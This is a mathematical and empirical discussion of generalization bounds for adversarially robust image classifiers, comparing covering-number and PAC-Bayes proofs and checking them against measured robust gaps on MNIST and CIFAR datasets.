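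The theorem's assumptions are milder than those of the bounds for particular attacks. Other activation functions work if they have bounded slope and are zero at zero, and the loss must lie between 0 and 1 and have bounded slope in the scores. The theorem places no condition on gradients, and the perturbation set can have any shape as long as B̃ bounds the length of its members.

The robust theorem fixes the norm limits and the loss, and therefore γ, before training, whereas the final theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holds for all norms and all γ at once. Applying the robust theorem to the norms of a trained network requires the usual extra step of dividing δ among a grid of possible limits, which adds only logarithmic terms. The Frobenius-norm bound needs the same step.

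### In what sense the robust bound matches the standard one

The bound in *Bridging the Gap* has the same form as the earlier version of Bartlett and colleagues' standard bound, which used the sum of all absolute weights, with B̃ in place of B. The paper describes its result as matching the best standard bound, but the final version of Bartlett's bound replaces that sum with the norm ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁, which is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of √h.

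If all weights within a layer of the made-up network have about the same size, the sum of absolute weights is 2,500 times the spectral norm, while ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁ is 112 times the spectral norm. The complexity term rises from 5.6 to about 125. The cruder count of matrices, using spectral norms, gave 6.3. So the older method can give the smaller bound for dense weights, and the newer one gives the smaller bound when most weights are close to zero. The paper stresses that width and dimension appear only in logarithms, which is true of the explicit factors but not of the norms. For an h × h matrix, b_i/β_i can be as large as h^{3/2}.

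A uniform cover built this way cannot give the final, sharper robust bound. For a single unit, ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and approximating all vectors of limited Euclidean length in every direction requires a list whose log-size grows like d. A proof of the sharper bound would have to use the fact that attacked inputs stay near the training inputs, or avoid covers altogether.

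The attack norm affects the bound only through B̃, which equals B + ε for a Euclidean attack and can be as large as B + ε√d for an ℓ∞ attack. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' lower bound for the robust margins of deep networks. The upper and lower bounds still differ by the sum of norm ratios and some logarithms, as they do without an adversary.

The paper concludes that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical". For fixed weights and a fixed margin, whether this holds depends on the data. The usual ℓ∞ radius increases the length factor B̃ by 6% for a CIFAR-10 image of typical length, but by about 90% on MNIST. The large robust gap on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot come from B̃. If the bound explains the gap at all, it must do so through the weights and margins that adversarial training produces.

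### A recent use, and a logarithm

Counting weight matrices also works for more specialised networks. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, applies the idea to unfolding networks, whose layers are the successive steps of an optimisation algorithm. They reconstruct a signal, such as a medical image, from a small number of noisy measurements. All layers in the network that Kouni studies share one learned matrix. If the matrix has m rows, the bound on the gap in squared error grows roughly like

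$$\sqrt{\frac{mL\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{n}} .$$

This rate omits constants and cannot hold for very small ε, since it vanishes at ε = 0 while the ordinary gap does not. The result covers only the fast gradient method with a Euclidean limit, so it bounds the gap for that attack's loss, not the robust gap. It also requires the gradient's norm to stay above some κ > 0, as in Farnia and colleagues. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with ten layers, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 multiplied the measured gap by 6.4, compared with 8.3 for the formula.

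Kouni presents the logarithm as an improvement on earlier bounds, which grow in proportion to ε and to the product of the layers' norms. The improvement comes from assuming that the outputs have bounded norm and doesn't depend on the unfolding structure. Under this assumption, Dudley's integral has a fixed upper limit, and the network's sensitivity to its weights enters only through the logarithm of the covering number.

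The ramp loss permits the same step for ordinary networks, because it never exceeds 1. Let P be the number of weights and r = B̃∏M_j/γ. Stopping the integral at ½ in the proof of Xiao and colleagues gives a complexity of at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{P\,\big(1+\ln(12Lr)\big)}{n}} .$$

This bound is smaller than the published one whenever at least one training example has a robust margin of at least γ, because r is then at least 0.7. The product of norms is now inside a logarithm, and the rest is close to the classical parameter-counting bound. Counting matrices on a grid therefore gives no reason to expect the gap to grow in proportion to that product. The random draws used in *Bridging the Gap* are different because their number depends on the norms.

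### The three bounds side by side

The table leaves out the margin, 1/√n and the product of the layers' norms, which appear in all three bounds for deep networks. The last column gives the length factor under an ℓ∞ attack.

| Bound | Norms | Depth | Width | Input dimension, apart from the length factor | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | those of the standard cover used | √L times the standard factor | logarithmic, apart from the norms | √d, from the grid | B + ε√d, and ln ε from the grid |
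| Xiao and colleagues (2026) | Frobenius | √(L ln L) | h | counts as a width, so h ≥ d | √d(B_∞ + ε) |
| *Bridging the Gap* | spectral, and sum of absolute weights | L^{3/2} if all layers have equal norm ratios | logarithmic, but norm ratios up to h^{3/2} | logarithmic, apart from the norms | B + ε√d |

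## How does the PAC-Bayes proof reach almost the standard bound?

The worst-case attack changes with the network, so the covering proofs compare two networks' robust losses at one shared input. Xiao and colleagues (2023) used the same idea in a PAC-Bayes proof to extend the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues to attacks of Euclidean length up to ε. The complexity term is the same, except that B becomes B + ε.

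### A minimum moves no further than the function

Let g_w(x) be a single number that a network with weights w computes from the input x, such as the difference between two scores, and change the weights to w′. The argument with a shared input works for minima as it did for maxima. Compare the two functions at the worst input of whichever has the smaller minimum. The other function cannot be below its own minimum there, so

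$$\Big|\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}g_w(x')-\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}g_{w'}(x')\Big|\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big|g_w(x')-g_{w'}(x')\big| .$$

The key lemma of Xiao and colleagues combines this inequality with a bound on the norm of points in the ball. Suppose the change of weights alters g by at most a‖x‖ at every input x, where a does not depend on x. Every point in the ball has norm at most ‖x‖ + ε, so the minimum of g over the ball changes by at most a(‖x‖ + ε).

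If g(x) = wx, with x = 1 and ε = 0.5, the adversary can choose any input from 0.5 to 1.5. For w = 0.1, the worst input is 0.5 and the minimum of g is 0.05. For w = −0.1, the worst input is 1.5 and the minimum is −0.15. The worst input moves from one end of the range to the other, but the minimum changes by only 0.2. The lemma's bound on this change is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is the difference between the two functions at 1.5. When w moves from −0.1 to −0.3, the change equals the bound, because the worst input stays at 1.5 and the minimum falls from −0.15 to −0.45.

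### Why the margin works and the scores do not

The inequality requires each worst input to minimise the function, so that any other input gives a value at least as high. A vector of scores has no such minimum. The adversary minimises the margin, and two inputs with nearly the same margin can have very different scores. In the two-unit network for which the standard proof failed, the scores jumped from (0, 1.01) to (5, 6) while the robust margin changed by only 0.01.

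The inequality can also fail for individual scores. The first score in that example jumped from 0 to 5 because the adversary was not minimising it. The inequality applies only to the quantity that the attack minimises, and only if the attack finds the true minimum, so it does not cover the margin under FGM or a few steps of PGD.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the original problem, bounding the change in the scores, unsolved. They show instead that the PAC-Bayes proof can do without it. For any two classes i and j, they define the robust pairwise margin

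$$\mathrm{RM}_{ij}(w,x)=\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f_w(x')_i-f_w(x')_j\big].$$

The robust margin of an example with label y is the smallest RM_yj over all other classes j, because the minimums over perturbations and classes can be taken in either order. So if noise in the weights changes every pairwise margin by less than γ/2, it also changes the robust margin by less than γ/2.

### The effect of noise at an attacked input

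The lemma needs a bound on how far noise moves an ordinary margin at a fixed input, and Neyshabur and colleagues had already supplied one. Let U_i be the noise in layer i, with spectral norm at most ‖W_i‖₂/L, and let Δ_i be the length of the resulting change in that layer's output. Then

$$\Delta_{i+1}\le\big(\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\big)\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\,\|x\|\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2 .$$

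The first term passes on the change from the layers below, and the second adds the change that layer i + 1 itself causes. Each layer multiplies an existing change by at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_{i+1}‖₂. The product of the L factors of 1 + 1/L is less than e, which explains the e in the original inequality. If the noise could be as large as the weights, each factor would be 2 and the product would be 2^L.

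The difference between two scores changes by at most twice as much as the score vector. An ordinary pairwise margin thus changes by at most a constant times ‖x‖, as the key lemma requires, and the lemma gives

$$\big|\mathrm{RM}_{ij}(w+u,x)-\mathrm{RM}_{ij}(w,x)\big|\;\le\;2e\,(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

For B = 10 and ε = 0.5, the attack makes this limit 5% larger. The perturbation radius enters the complexity term nowhere else.

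### From noisy networks back to the trained one

R̃_γ(f) denotes the probability that a new example has a robust margin of at most γ, and R̃_{n,γ}(f) denotes the fraction of training examples with such a margin. R̃₀(f) is the robust test error if a tie between two classes counts as an error.

Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise moves every pairwise robust margin by less than γ/2 at every permitted input. Discard all other noise, and let w̃ stand for the weights with noise of this kind. Then

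$$\tilde R_0(f_w)\le\tilde R_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w}),\qquad \tilde R_{n,\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})\le\tilde R_{n,\gamma}(f_w).$$

For example, let γ = 4. If the trained network has a robust margin of −0.1 on a new example, the noisy network's robust margin there is below 1.9, so the example counts as an error at level 2. If the noisy network has a robust margin of 2 or less on a training example, the trained network's robust margin on that example is below 4.

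The PAC-Bayes inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it can link the noisy network's test error at level γ/2 to its training error at the same level. Discarding the unsuitable noise raises the divergence KL to at most 2(KL + 1), because at least half of the probability remains. Putting the three steps together gives

$$\tilde R_0(f_w)\le\tilde R_{n,\gamma}(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\delta}}{n-1}} .$$

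Neyshabur and colleagues have the same lemma for ordinary margins, with the same constants.

### How much noise the margin allows

In a plain ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves the function unchanged. One can therefore rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β, the geometric mean of the original norms. Rescaling doesn't change the outputs on clean or attacked inputs, so it also preserves the robust margins.

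The proof next adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and takes P to be the same Gaussian distribution centred at zero. By a standard tail bound, the spectral norm of an h × h noise matrix exceeds t with probability at most 2h·exp(−t²/(2hσ²)). If t is chosen so that this probability is at most 1/(2L) for each of the L layers, then with probability at least ½ every noise matrix has spectral norm at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). For L = 5 and h = 500, this limit is about 96σ.

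Inserting it into the inequality for the robust margin, and requiring the result to be at most γ/2, leads to

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,L\,(B+\varepsilon)\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4Lh)}} .$$

The 42 is 4√2·e², rounded up. One factor e comes from the layer-by-layer argument, and the other leaves room for an approximation to β. The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of the ‖W_i‖_F², so the divergence becomes

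$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=882\,\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(4Lh)}{\gamma^2}\,\Phi(f),$$

where Φ(f) is the spectral complexity from the standard theorem. An attack thus lowers the permitted noise by the factor B/(B + ε). This raises the divergence by the square of (B + ε)/B, and the square root in the lemma undoes the squaring.

### A grid over norms

P must not depend on the training data, but in the calculation so far it does, because σ depends on β, which comes from the trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore fix a list of values β̃ in advance, prove the bound for each of them, and apply the one closest to β. If β̃ differs from β by at most β/L, replacing β with β̃ changes β^{L−1} by at most a factor of e.

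The list can be short because the theorem is trivial for extreme norms. If β^L(B + ε) is below γ/2, the scores are so small that no robust margin exceeds γ, and R̃_{n,γ} is 1. If β^L(B + ε) is above γ√n/2, the complexity term exceeds 1. Between these limits, about L·n^{1/(2L)} values are enough, which is about 15 for five layers and 50,000 examples. Dividing δ among 15 values adds only ln 15 ≈ 2.7 to the logarithm in the bound.

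Xiao and colleagues describe the grid but do not work out its range under attack. Neyshabur and colleagues give the range without an adversary, and replacing B with B + ε at both ends leaves the number of grid values unchanged. Within this range, the noise is also at most 1/L of each layer's norm, as required, because this only needs β^L(B + ε) to exceed about 0.09γ.

### The theorem beside the standard one

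Let no input from the data distribution be longer than B. For every γ > 0 fixed in advance, the theorem of Xiao and colleagues is that with probability at least 1 − δ, all ReLU networks of depth L and width at most h satisfy

$$\tilde R_0(f)\;\le\;\tilde R_{n,\gamma}(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+\ln\frac{Ln}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

| | Standard theorem (2017) | Robust theorem (2023) |
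|---|---|---|
| Error on new data | the input is misclassified | some point within ε of the input is misclassified |
| Training term | examples with margin at most γ | examples with robust margin at most γ |
| Input length | B | B + ε |
| Depth and width | L²h ln(Lh) | L²h ln(Lh) |
| Weights | Φ(f) | Φ(f) |
| Confidence | ln(Ln/δ) | ln(Ln/δ) |

Setting ε = 0 recovers the standard theorem. Unlike the FGM bound of Farnia and colleagues, the robust theorem doesn't require a lower limit κ on the loss gradient or a smooth activation function. In the earlier example with five layers of norm 1, the FGM bound had an extra factor of 13 even for the most favourable κ, which the robust theorem doesn't have.

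The constant inside the O is about 320 in the proof. Even if it were 1, the width and depth alone could make the bound vacuous. If the training term is below 1, then β^L(B + ε) is at least γ/2, and Φ(f) is at least Lβ^{2L}. The main term under the square root is therefore at least L³h ln(Lh)/(4n). For L = 5, h = 500 and n = 50,000, this is 2.4, so the bound exceeds 1 for every choice of weights.

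The published formula also divides the logarithm ln(Ln/δ) by γ², which the proof does not justify when γ is greater than 1. This hardly matters, because the main term is much larger than the logarithm. In the same example with δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 17, while the main term (the main part of the numerator divided by γ²) is at least 122,000.

Xiao and colleagues call R̃₀(f) − R̃_{n,γ}(f) the robust generalization gap, but R̃_{n,γ}(f) includes training examples with small positive robust margins as well as robust training errors. Suppose a network makes robust errors on 4% of its training examples, and another 30% have positive robust margins of at most γ. If the complexity term were 5 percentage points, the theorem would allow a robust test error of 39%, which is 35 points above the robust training error. The theorem therefore allows a large gap between robust test and training error,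 even with a small complexity term, when many training examples have small robust margins.

### Attacks in other norms

For an attack in the ℓ_p norm, Xiao and colleagues measure the inputs in that norm as well. If B_p is the largest ℓ_p norm of an input, their bound replaces B + ε with

$$\max\{1,\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}\}\,(B_p+\varepsilon).$$

As in the covering bound that counts weight matrices, the proof converts the norm of the whole attacked input to Euclidean length, so the conversion factor multiplies B_p as well as ε. This makes the bound larger than the attack requires. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has an ℓ∞ norm of at most 1, and with ε = 8/255 the formula gives 55.4 × 1.031 ≈ 57.2. But an image of typical Euclidean length, 29.7, cannot become longer than 31.4 under this attack. For MNIST with ε = 0.3, the formula gives 36.4, compared with 17.8 for a typical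 digit under attack. The formula also doesn't reduce to the standard bound at ε = 0, because √d·B_∞ remains in place of B.

For ℓ1 attacks the factor is 1, but the formula is even looser because the average CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 norm (the sum of its 3,072 pixel values) of about 1,454, which is 49 times the typical Euclidean length.

The only property of an attacked input that the PAC-Bayes proof uses is its Euclidean length. The proof therefore also works with the smaller bound on that length in *Bridging the Gap*, B + ε·max{1, d^{1/2−1/p}}, which converts only the perturbation from the ℓp norm to the Euclidean norm.

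### Perturbation sets that are not balls

The proof of the key inequality doesn't use the shape of the ball, so Xiao and colleagues let the adversary choose from any set C(x) of inputs, as long as no input in the set has norm greater than D. The theorem then holds with D in place of B + ε. They define D using the training examples alone, but the proof also needs this limit to hold for new inputs, because the noise condition must hold for every input the distribution can produce.

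If an attack only rearranges an image's pixels, such as by a cyclic shift of any size, the image vector's length stays the same. Then D = B, and the complexity term is exactly the standard one.

In an extreme case, C(x) contains every input of length up to B, so the adversary may replace an image with any other. D is still B. A network must now give the same answer everywhere to be robustly correct on any input, so it can be robustly correct on at most one class. With ten equally common classes, its robust error is at least 90% on new data and roughly that on the training data. The robust gap is small, but only because the network fails on both. The complexity term depends on how long the attacked inputs can be, not on how much harm they do. That harm shows up in the training term, or in the weights and margins of the trained network.

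### Residual networks and other architectures

Residual networks add each layer's input to its output. Xiao and colleagues treat a simplified version,

$$f^1(x)=W_1x,\qquad f^i(x)=W_i\,\phi(f^{i-1}(x))+f^{i-1}(x).$$

A layer of this kind stretches changes by at most ‖W_i‖₂ + 1. Their theorem has the same form as before, with Φ replaced by

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{res}}(f)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\big(\|W_i\|_2+1\big)^2\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(\|W_i\|_2+1)^2}.$$

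Because of the added 1, the product grows with depth even when every layer has spectral norm 1. With 20 such layers it is 2²⁰, or about a million, whereas the product of the norms in a plain network is 1.

The published proof for residual networks has a gap. It establishes the effect of noise on the network and then states the final bound, but the noise calculation for plain networks first rescales all layers to the same norm, which can change a residual network's output. With one unit per layer, W₁ = W₂ = 1 and x = 1, the output is 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling W₁ and halving W₂ changes it to 1 + 2 = 3.

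Giving each layer its own noise level, proportional to ‖W_i‖₂ + 1, can close the gap. The divergence then contains exactly the sum in Φ_res. But the grid now has to cover L norms instead of one, so the logarithm of its size grows roughly in proportion to L. This adds a term under the square root that is usually small compared with L²h. The FGM bound of Farnia and colleagues, which also involves activation functions that do not allow rescaling, contains a term of this kind.

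The argument extends to other architectures once we can bound the effect of noise on the ordinary margin. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (2024) derives such a bound for networks that take graphs as input. The bound depends on the layers' spectral norms and on the norm of the matrix that mixes neighbouring nodes' features. A separate step then extends it to the robust margin. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same approach for a broader family of graph networks.

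Other papers keep the architecture but address different questions. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) uses the key lemma to study robust fairness, or how evenly robust accuracy is spread across classes. *S2O* (2026) reuses the robust-margin lemmas and adds correlations between weights, which the original proof leaves out because its noise is independent.

### Were the earlier extra terms only mathematics?

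Before 2023, every bound for deep networks under attack either had extra factors that its standard counterpart lacked or replaced the robust loss with a surrogate. The bound that Xiao and colleagues prove does not have the extra factors. They conclude from this that the differences between earlier robust bounds and standard ones are "solely due to mathematical issues" and do not contribute to robust generalization being so much worse in practice.

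They name three quantities that can still differ between standard and adversarial training. Attacked inputs are longer than clean ones, robust margins are smaller than standard margins, and the trained weights have a different Φ(f). They consider input length unimportant because training can hardly control it, and regard Φ(f) relative to the margin as the likely cause.

The part about the extra factors is largely right. If two upper bounds hold for the same quantity, that quantity cannot exceed the smaller one, so an extra factor in the larger bound is not evidence of the quantity's true size. For example, the factor 1/κ in the FGM bound is not inherent to robust learning, because the bound on robust error does not contain it. Whether the factor is needed for the FGM loss remains open, because Farnia and colleagues compare the FGM error on new data with the FGM error on the training data.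 The 2023 theorem also bounds the FGM error on new data, but its training term uses the exact worst case, which may give a much larger error than FGM.

The claim that the new bound is tighter than all earlier norm-based ones needs more support. Xiao and colleagues argue that the covering bounds are larger than the standard bound of Bartlett and colleagues. But the standard PAC-Bayes bound is also at least as large as Bartlett's, so their argument doesn't settle which robust bound is smaller.

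The published covering bound that counts weight matrices uses Frobenius norms and is usually much larger than the PAC-Bayes bound. With spectral norms, the two are close for the made-up five-layer network. Without constants, the covering term is 6.3 and the PAC-Bayes term is 5.6, although including the logarithm raises the PAC-Bayes term to 15.6. If every layer is a rotation, the PAC-Bayes term is about 11 times as large as the covering term.

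The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the later covering bound in *Bridging the Gap* when the weights are dense. That paper remarks, citing Bartlett and colleagues, that PAC-Bayes bounds are less tight than those from Rademacher complexity. This is true of the final standard bound but not always of the robust one. For the made-up network with dense weights, the robust covering bound has a complexity term of 125, about 22 times the PAC-Bayes term without logarithms. The covering bound is tighter when most units have no sizeable weights.

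Similar upper bounds do not imply that robust and standard generalization are equally hard. If both bounds are above 1, a network could have a standard generalization gap of 5 percentage points and a robust gap of 50 without contradicting either bound. Only a lower bound or a measurement could show whether the gaps are similar.

A robust bound with the standard complexity term follows from the standard proof. An attack of Euclidean length ε lowers a margin by at most 2εP, where P is the product of the spectral norms, so the robust test error is at most the probability that a new example has an ordinary margin of 2εP or less. With a grid over values of P, the standard proof bounds this probability by the fraction of training examples with an ordinary margin of at most γ + 2εP, plus a complexity term that contains B but not ε. For five layers of norm 2 and ε = 0.5, a training example counts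 as an error in this bound unless its ordinary margin exceeds γ + 32.

The 2023 theorem thus improves mainly on the training term, which counts exact robust margins instead of this pessimistic estimate. For fixed weights and a fixed γ, its complexity term exceeds the standard one by at most the factor (B + ε)/B. But experiments compare networks with different weights, one trained on clean inputs and the other on attacked ones. The proof cannot show whether adversarial training raises Φ(f)/γ² enough to explain the gap between them, or whether the gap has a cause that no norm of the weights captures.

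## Do the bounds account for the gap that is measured?

Only measurement can show whether adversarial training raises Φ(f)/γ² enough to explain the large robust gap. For their 2023 paper, Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier with 19 layers of weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. They used both ordinary and adversarial training on each dataset, and compared the measured gaps with the values of the standard and robust PAC-Bayes bounds.

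| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gap, ordinary training | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Standard bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust gap, adversarial training | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |
| Increase in the gap, in percentage points | 8.5 | 42.2 | 55.2 |
| Robust gap divided by standard gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
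| Robust bound divided by standard bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

All six bounds are vacuous, and even the smallest is more than ten thousand times too large to guarantee anything. If the bounds are useful at all, it is because of how they change from one network to another.

### Three datasets and two orderings

Both the gap and the bound are larger for adversarial training on every dataset. The bound's increase ranks the datasets in the same order as the gap's increase in percentage points, with MNIST lowest and CIFAR-100 highest. The gap's increase as a ratio gives the reverse order. It is largest on MNIST, where the bound hardly changes, and smallest on CIFAR-100.

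The theorem gives no reason to prefer ratios or percentage points, because it only sets an upper bound on the gap. But a gap cannot exceed 100%, so one of 23.61% can grow by at most a factor of 4.2, while one of 1.13% could grow 88-fold. Percentage points are therefore probably the fairer comparison, but a random ordering of three datasets would match the measured one in one case out of six.

The bounds put 13 of the 15 possible pairs of networks in the right order and fail on the other two, both of which compare networks across datasets. Ordinary training on CIFAR-100 gives a bound 5.7 times as large as adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does, yet its gap is less than half as large. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training on MNIST have almost the same gap, but their bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000.

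The bound exceeds the measured gap by a factor of about 330,000 for adversarial training on MNIST and about 21 trillion for adversarial training on CIFAR-100. Because these factors differ so much, the bound is not reliable even as a relative measure of the gap across the two datasets.

### How nineteen small increases become a large one

The attack directly affects the robust bound only through the input's norm, which it increases by at most 6% for a typical CIFAR-10 image at the usual radius. The weights and the margin must therefore account for nearly all of the 45-fold rise, a factor of about 42.

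The published table gives only the final bounds, so it doesn't show how much of this factor comes from the spectral norms, the norm ratios or the margin. If the margin and the norm ratios stay the same and the spectral norms of all 19 layers grow by the same factor, an increase of roughly 22% per layer is enough to produce the factor of about 42, since 42^(1/19) ≈ 1.22. If the margin also halves, 17% is enough. For CIFAR-100, the figure with an unchanged margin is again about 22%.

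On MNIST, an attack with the usual radius of 0.3 can increase the Euclidean norm of a typical digit image by about 90%. That leaves a factor of only 1.3 to come from the weights and the margin, or just over 1% per layer. If Xiao and colleagues used this radius, the bound implies that the two MNIST networks have nearly the same weight norms and margins, even though their generalization gaps differ by a factor of 8.6.

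The 45-fold rise on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects the network's depth as much as its training. In a five-layer network, the same 22% increase per layer would raise the bound only 2.7-fold. Nothing suggests that the true gap compounds with depth in this way.

The covering bound that has the product of norms inside a logarithm barely rises under the same change. For a 19-layer network, if the ratio of the norms to the margin (including input length) rises from 10⁹ to 42 × 10⁹, that bound rises by about 7%. So a 45-fold rise in one upper bound is no reason to expect the gap to rise 45-fold, or by any other particular amount.

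### Separating the attack from the weights

In the 2023 table, the adversarially trained network has different weights from the standard one, and its gap is also measured under attack. Xiao and colleagues try to separate these two effects in their 2026 paper on covering numbers. They measure the generalization gap of standard and adversarially trained VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, both with and without an attack. The PGD attacks have radius 8/255 and use 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

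| Training | Inputs | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

Xiao and colleagues treat each gap as roughly proportional to C × W. C depends on the input length, depth, width and sample size, and is larger under attack. W is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, divided by the margin, so it depends on training. Changing only the weights raises the gap from 10.45% to 26.34%, a factor of 2.5. Adding the attack raises it to 58.90%, a further factor of 2.2. In percentage points, the weights account for 15.9 of the 48.5-point difference and the attack for 32.6.

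This division depends on which change comes first. If we add the attack first, the gap falls from 10.45% to 0%, and changing the weights then raises it by 58.9 points. Xiao and colleagues exclude the 0% gap as degenerate, because the ordinarily trained network fails on every attacked image in both the training and test sets. That is reasonable for the bound, which holds whatever C and W are because the training term is already 1. But excluding it leaves only three gaps, and any two factors greater than 1 would put them in the observed order.

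The factor C is also a problem, because in the 2026 bound it grows under attack mainly through the width h, which comes from counting weight matrices and may not affect the true gap. Its only counterpart in the 2023 bound is the input length, which grows by 6% under attack. With the weights fixed, that growth is far too small to explain a gap that more than doubles.

The margin could make up the difference. Xiao and colleagues set γ to the 5th percentile of the training margins, which they measure on clean images after ordinary training and on attacked images after adversarial training. Their comparison uses the same W for both gaps of the adversarially trained network, but a standard bound for that network should use its clean margins, which are larger. If its clean margin were about 2.1 times its robust margin, the 2023 bound would rise by the measured factor of 2.2. The published margins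 cannot test this, because the clean margins come from one network and the attacked margins from another.

Training at several radii gives further evidence that input length matters little. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the robust gap of ResNet-18, a residual network, grows as the radius increases from 0 to 8/255. The gap is already large at 2/255, where the attack can lengthen a typical CIFAR-10 image by only 1.5%. Each radius requires a new training run, so the weights and margins may also differ.

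The norms move in the predicted direction. In a study of 88 trained models, Xiao and colleagues consistently find a larger W after adversarial training across several VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The product of norms in their second bound, which uses the largest ℓ1 norm of any row in each layer, is also larger. Adversarial training also gives smaller margins at the 1st, 3rd and 5th percentiles, but they consider this a modest contribution to the increase in W, so most of the increase comes from the norms. Even with the weight decay that gave the smallest product of norms, the product reached 6.01 × 10¹² with adversarial training, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training.

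Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training examples, so the optimisation must find weights with large norms, which generalize badly. The experiment concerns Frobenius norms, and a matrix's Frobenius norm can grow while its spectral norm stays the same.

### Ranking 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the spectral norms directly on many more networks. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, varying eight settings, including the architecture, training method, optimizer, data augmentation, extra training data and early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, and two variants, TRADES and MART. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the robust gaps ranged from 0% to 70%.

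Kim and colleagues compute Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the robust gap. A measure orders a pair of networks correctly if the network with the larger value also has the larger gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure orders all pairs correctly, −1 if it orders none correctly, and 0 if it orders half correctly. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.18 means that the measure orders 59% of the pairs correctly.

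| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar training loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Inverse margin, attacked inputs | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Mean probability margin, attacked inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

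Kim and colleagues find almost no relation between the robust gap and the product of spectral norms, the central factor in the bounds, and no strong correlation under any condition they examined. This counts against the view that spectral complexity drives the gap but doesn't refute it, because they test norms and margins separately, not the ratio in the bounds. The product varies so much between deep networks that the full ratio would probably rank them much as the product does, but they do not check this.

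Frobenius norms correlate better with the gap when the networks share an architecture. The logarithm of their product runs from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for a wider and deeper residual network, so differences due to architecture are much larger than those due to training. But among networks with similar training loss on attacked examples, the correlation drops to 0.11, so much of it may reflect how closely each network fits its training data.

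When only the training method changes, the average correlation is 0.48 for the Frobenius product and 0.15 for the spectral product. These comparisons resemble the one between ordinary and adversarial training, but a measure can score well on them even if it only separates networks that fail on attacked training images from those that don't. With four training methods, half of all pairs include an ordinarily trained network, which usually has a small robust gap only because it fails on attacked training images as well as attacked test images.

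The path norm is the most consistent of the weight measures. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. Unlike a product of layer norms, this sum depends on whether strong connections in one layer lead to strong connections in the next. Its greater consistency suggests that the bounds lose useful information by treating each layer separately.

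Kim and colleagues also examined over 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Among CIFAR-100 networks with the same architecture, the correlation with the measured gap is 0.55 for the path norm and 0.30 for the Frobenius product. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding correlations are 0.24 and 0.12, and they vary widely between architectures.

### Why large margins go with large gaps

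The bounds divide by the margin, so larger margins should go with smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues find the opposite for the mean probability margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. On attacked training images, its correlation with the gap is 0.79, so it puts about 90% of pairs in the opposite order to the one the bounds suggest. They conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization.

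The way the gap is calculated explains part of this result. Some networks reach 100% robust accuracy on the training data, but none exceeds 65% on the test data, so a network that fits nearly all attacked training images has a large gap. It also has large probability margins, almost by definition. When the networks have similar training losses, the correlation falls to 0.13.

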